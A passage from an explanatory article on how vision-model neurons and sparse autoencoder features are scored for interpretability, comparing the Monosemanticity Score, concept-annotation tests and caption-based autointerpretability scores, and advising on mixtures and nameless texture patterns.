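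These results support using the measures to estimate how people see a set of images, but they don't show whether the images look alike because of what activates the neuron. Dreyer and colleagues make a similar point about pairs of neurons. A model like CLIP represents the stripes of a zebra and a striped boarfish as similar, but a network that has to tell the two animals apart may treat their stripes very differently.

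### The Monosemanticity Score

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, avoid choosing a fixed number of top images. They use a whole dataset, rescale the neuron's activations to run from 0 to 1, and give each pair of images more weight if both activate the neuron strongly. With ãᵢ for the rescaled activation on image i, the Monosemanticity Score is

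MS = Σ ãᵢãⱼ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) / Σ ãᵢãⱼ, summed over all i ≠ j.

The formula printed in Pach and colleagues' paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. A feature fully active on 1% of images could then score at most 0.0001. Since they report scores as high as 1.00, they presumably used the weighted average.

In the user study, 71 people compared 1,000 pairs of neurons. They saw the 16 most activating images for each neuron and chose the set whose images looked more alike and more focused on one thing. Each pair received three answers, and the majority agreed with the score in 56% of cases when the two neurons' scores were less than 0.1 apart, and in over 90% when the gap was largest. Small differences in the score therefore don't reliably predict which neuron people will choose. The neurons came from the last layer of CLIP and from SAEs trained on the last layers of CLIP and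 SigLIP, where textures are probably less common than in early layers.

The score is also hard to compare across embeddings. CLIP's own neurons averaged 0.0135 with DINOv2 as the embedding, but 0.48 with a smaller version of CLIP. With either embedding, the neurons' scores hardly differed from one another. This is probably because these neurons are active to some degree on nearly every image, so nearly every pair of images counts toward the score. The score is then close to the average similarity of any two images in the dataset, whatever the neuron detects. SAE features are inactive on most images, so their scores depend much more on what activates them.

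SAE features from layer 11 of CLIP averaged 0.03 to 0.06 with DINOv2 as the embedding, while those from layer 22 averaged 0.14 to 0.23. The layer 11 features may be more mixed, or more of them may respond to textures that occur on many kinds of object, which would produce the same difference if the embedding groups mainly by object.

One way to tell them apart is to repeat the calculation with different measures of similarity. Klindt and colleagues compared images by average colour, by LPIPS and by whether they had the same category label. The lattice neuron's images should be much more alike in texture than in category. The cat-and-stripes neuron's images should fall into two groups whether they are compared by texture or by category.

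### Taking a neuron apart

A sparse autoencoder can suggest how to group a neuron's images without anyone sorting them. Because it rebuilds each neuron's activation as a weighted sum of its features, a researcher can calculate how much each feature contributes on each image. For the cat-and-stripes neuron, one feature might supply most of the activation on cats and another on stripes. For the lattice neuron, the same feature might supply most of the activation on both screens and bags.

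Gorton's study of InceptionV1, which found features for the curve orientations that no single neuron covers, also gives examples of neurons that an SAE splits into separate features. Olah and colleagues could not categorise neuron 44 in conv2d1, an early layer. The SAE split it into features for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast, and stripes of any phase. Each of these is fairly easy to describe, so the neuron appears to be a mixture. Another neuron responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. The SAE split it into one feature for boundaries in general and another for boundaries with fur, both at the same angle.

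A neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations was a harder case. Two of its three main features each detected curves in one orientation, but the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a stronger penalty on activity. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger, as one would expect if the neuron is a mixture. Another check is to test curves at angles in between, which should be included in a single pattern that covers a wide range of angles but not in a mixture of two orientations.

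Gorton also sampled images from ten equal intervals between zero and the highest activation, to avoid relying on top images alone. If a neuron responded strongly to cats and less strongly to stripes, this sampling would reveal the stripes.

A split doesn't prove that the neuron was a mixture, because SAEs can also divide a single pattern. An SAE might learn one feature for lattices on screens and another for lattices on bags. In that case, seeing the screens should still help people predict the neuron's activity on the bags. More coherent features don't prove learning either. Klindt and colleagues found directions in a network's activity that had more similar top images than single neurons did, but the same advantage appeared in untrained networks.

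### Testing SAE features against human labels

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched SAE features with existing labels for 312 bird attributes, such as a spotted breast, and 80 categories of everyday objects. For each label, they looked for the feature with the highest F1 score. Because one concept may be spread over several features, they also tried joining up to three features with "or", which improved the match.

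A feature can match "spotted breast" because it responds to something else about the same birds. To test this, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of images that differ in one respect. They kept 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of scenes in which the model had removed one kind of object. If a solid breast becomes spotted, features matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. The score is

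Δ_added − Δ_removed,

where each Δ is the average change in whether any matched feature is active.

Trained SAEs scored clearly higher on matching and editing than untrained SAEs or random activations, but the average Monosemanticity Score hardly differed between them. Klotz and colleagues note that this score was not designed to rate a whole SAE, but the result is still a reason not to treat a high average as evidence of meaningful features. They also found that larger SAEs often matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits, so a good match with a label can be partly accidental.

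The evaluation covers only labeled concepts, so a feature for an unnamed lattice would remain unmatched, and a mixture might too. Klotz and colleagues suggest that some unmatched features capture low-level patterns or backgrounds but haven't tested this. Their editing method could help, because they gave the editing model a reference photograph as well as a text prompt for the birds. Someone could try giving it a picture of the lattice and asking it to apply the same surface to a plain bag.

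### Scoring features through captions

The most direct comparison of several measures comes from Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The hypothesis in the title holds that a network's activity is a sum of many nearly independent directions, each with a meaning people can understand. To test whether SAE features have such meanings, they adapted a method that researchers had developed for language models:

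1. Train an SAE on the patch vectors of an image model, and select the ten images that activate a feature most.
2. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have LLaVA 1.5, a model that handles images and text, describe the texture, shapes and colours in each square.
3. Give the language model Gemma the captions from five of the images, with the feature's activation in each square on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask for a one-sentence explanation.
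4. Give Gemma this explanation and the captions from the other five images and five random ones, and have it predict the activation in all 160 squares.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the feature's autointerpretability score.

They applied this to three types of SAE on three image models (DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP) and three sets of photographs, which gave 27 combinations with up to 200 features each. Shuffling the captions reduced the score to about zero, so Gemma's predictions depended on what was in the squares. In one test, the version of Gemma with 12 billion parameters scored 0.35 and the version with 26 billion scored 0.33.

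A comparison of the score with human judgement used answers from 16 of the 21 people recruited. For each of two features, one for branches and one for water, participants studied five images with the activations printed on them, wrote an explanation, and then predicted the activations in ten new images. Gemma's predictions correlated with the feature's activity at 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water, while people's predictions averaged 0.51 and 0.63.

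Gemma and people tended to predict the same images well, with a correlation of 0.62. But the correlation is based on only 14 images, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. Both features also have ordinary names, so the study can't show whether the score works for patterns without names.

The table averages the results over the nine combinations for each type of SAE. Reconstruction is the share of the variation in the image model's activity that the SAE reproduces.

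| SAE type | Share of features active | Reconstruction | Monosemanticity Score | Autointerpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | 50% | 0.96 | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.94 | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.35 |

All three types reconstruct the activity well. Matching pursuit, which adds one feature at a time, ranks last on the Monosemanticity Score but first on the autointerpretability score. Across the 27 combinations, the two scores did not correlate strongly with each other or with any of the standard measures.

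The standard measures mostly didn't agree with one another either. Only three pairs had correlations beyond ±0.6. They involved the share of active features, the highest similarity between two feature directions, and how far those directions lie from real patch vectors. Two of the three correlations had the opposite sign from the one the hypothesis predicts. For example, SAEs with fewer active features tended to have more similar feature directions, not more distinct ones.

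Part of the disagreement may come from how Chiaburu and colleagues calculated the Monosemanticity Score. They divide by the number of pairs, as in the formula Pach and colleagues printed, so rarely active features get low scores even if all their images look alike. The scores in the table do fall as the share of active features falls. This could also explain why DINOv2's own neurons beat SAE features on the Monosemanticity Score in all four layers tested but lost to them on the autointerpretability score.

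The correlations also compare averages for whole SAEs, so two measures could still rank the features within one SAE similarly by clarity. An SAE with half its features active is hardly sparse, so the results for the standard type may not apply to sparser SAEs.

### How a mixture can outscore a nameless pattern

The autointerpretability score relies on words for both the image captions and the explanation. If LLaVA describes every lattice, coarse or fine, as "a grid of thin lines", the captions give Gemma no basis for predicting which ones activate the lattice neuron. Cats and bold stripes are much easier to caption. A neuron explained as "close-ups of cats, or bold stripes" could therefore get a high score, while the lattice neuron, which responds to a single pattern, gets a low one.

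An explanation such as "a grid of thin lines" could also score well despite being too broad, because top-and-random samples rarely include another lattice. Rare patterns may not be tested at all, since Chiaburu and colleagues selected the features with the highest average activation across all images.

They acknowledge that captions lose visual information, that many of the explanations are generic, and that a low score may come from the captioning or the language model instead of the feature. They suggest giving a model the images directly. This would remove the captions but keep the one-sentence explanation. Replacing that sentence with exemplars would also remove the need for words.

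### Before calling a neuron uninterpretable

A low text score rules out only the phrases that someone tried, with one source of labels and one set of images. Calling a neuron uninterpretable is a much stronger claim, and researchers should make it only after trying explanations that don't depend on words.

Researchers can first draw images from the whole range of activations, group them by texture as well as by object, and see which SAE features contribute to each group. If there is more than one group, the tests of prediction and image editing can show whether the groups share a pattern. These tests take more work than the first checks, so it makes sense to keep them for neurons that matter to the study.

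If exemplars predict a neuron's activity on new images with a correlation of 0.8, while the best phrase reaches 0.39, the exemplars should be published as the neuron's explanation. For a mixture, the explanation should list the parts and how much of the neuron's activity each one accounts for. A list of two clear parts may be more useful than a vague phrase that covers both.

If every attempt to explain a neuron fails, "no explanation found" is more accurate than "uninterpretable", provided that the report lists the phrases, exemplars and similarity measures the researchers tried. Researchers should also include these neurons in the average when comparing explanation methods, since leaving them out would raise a method's score without improving its explanations.
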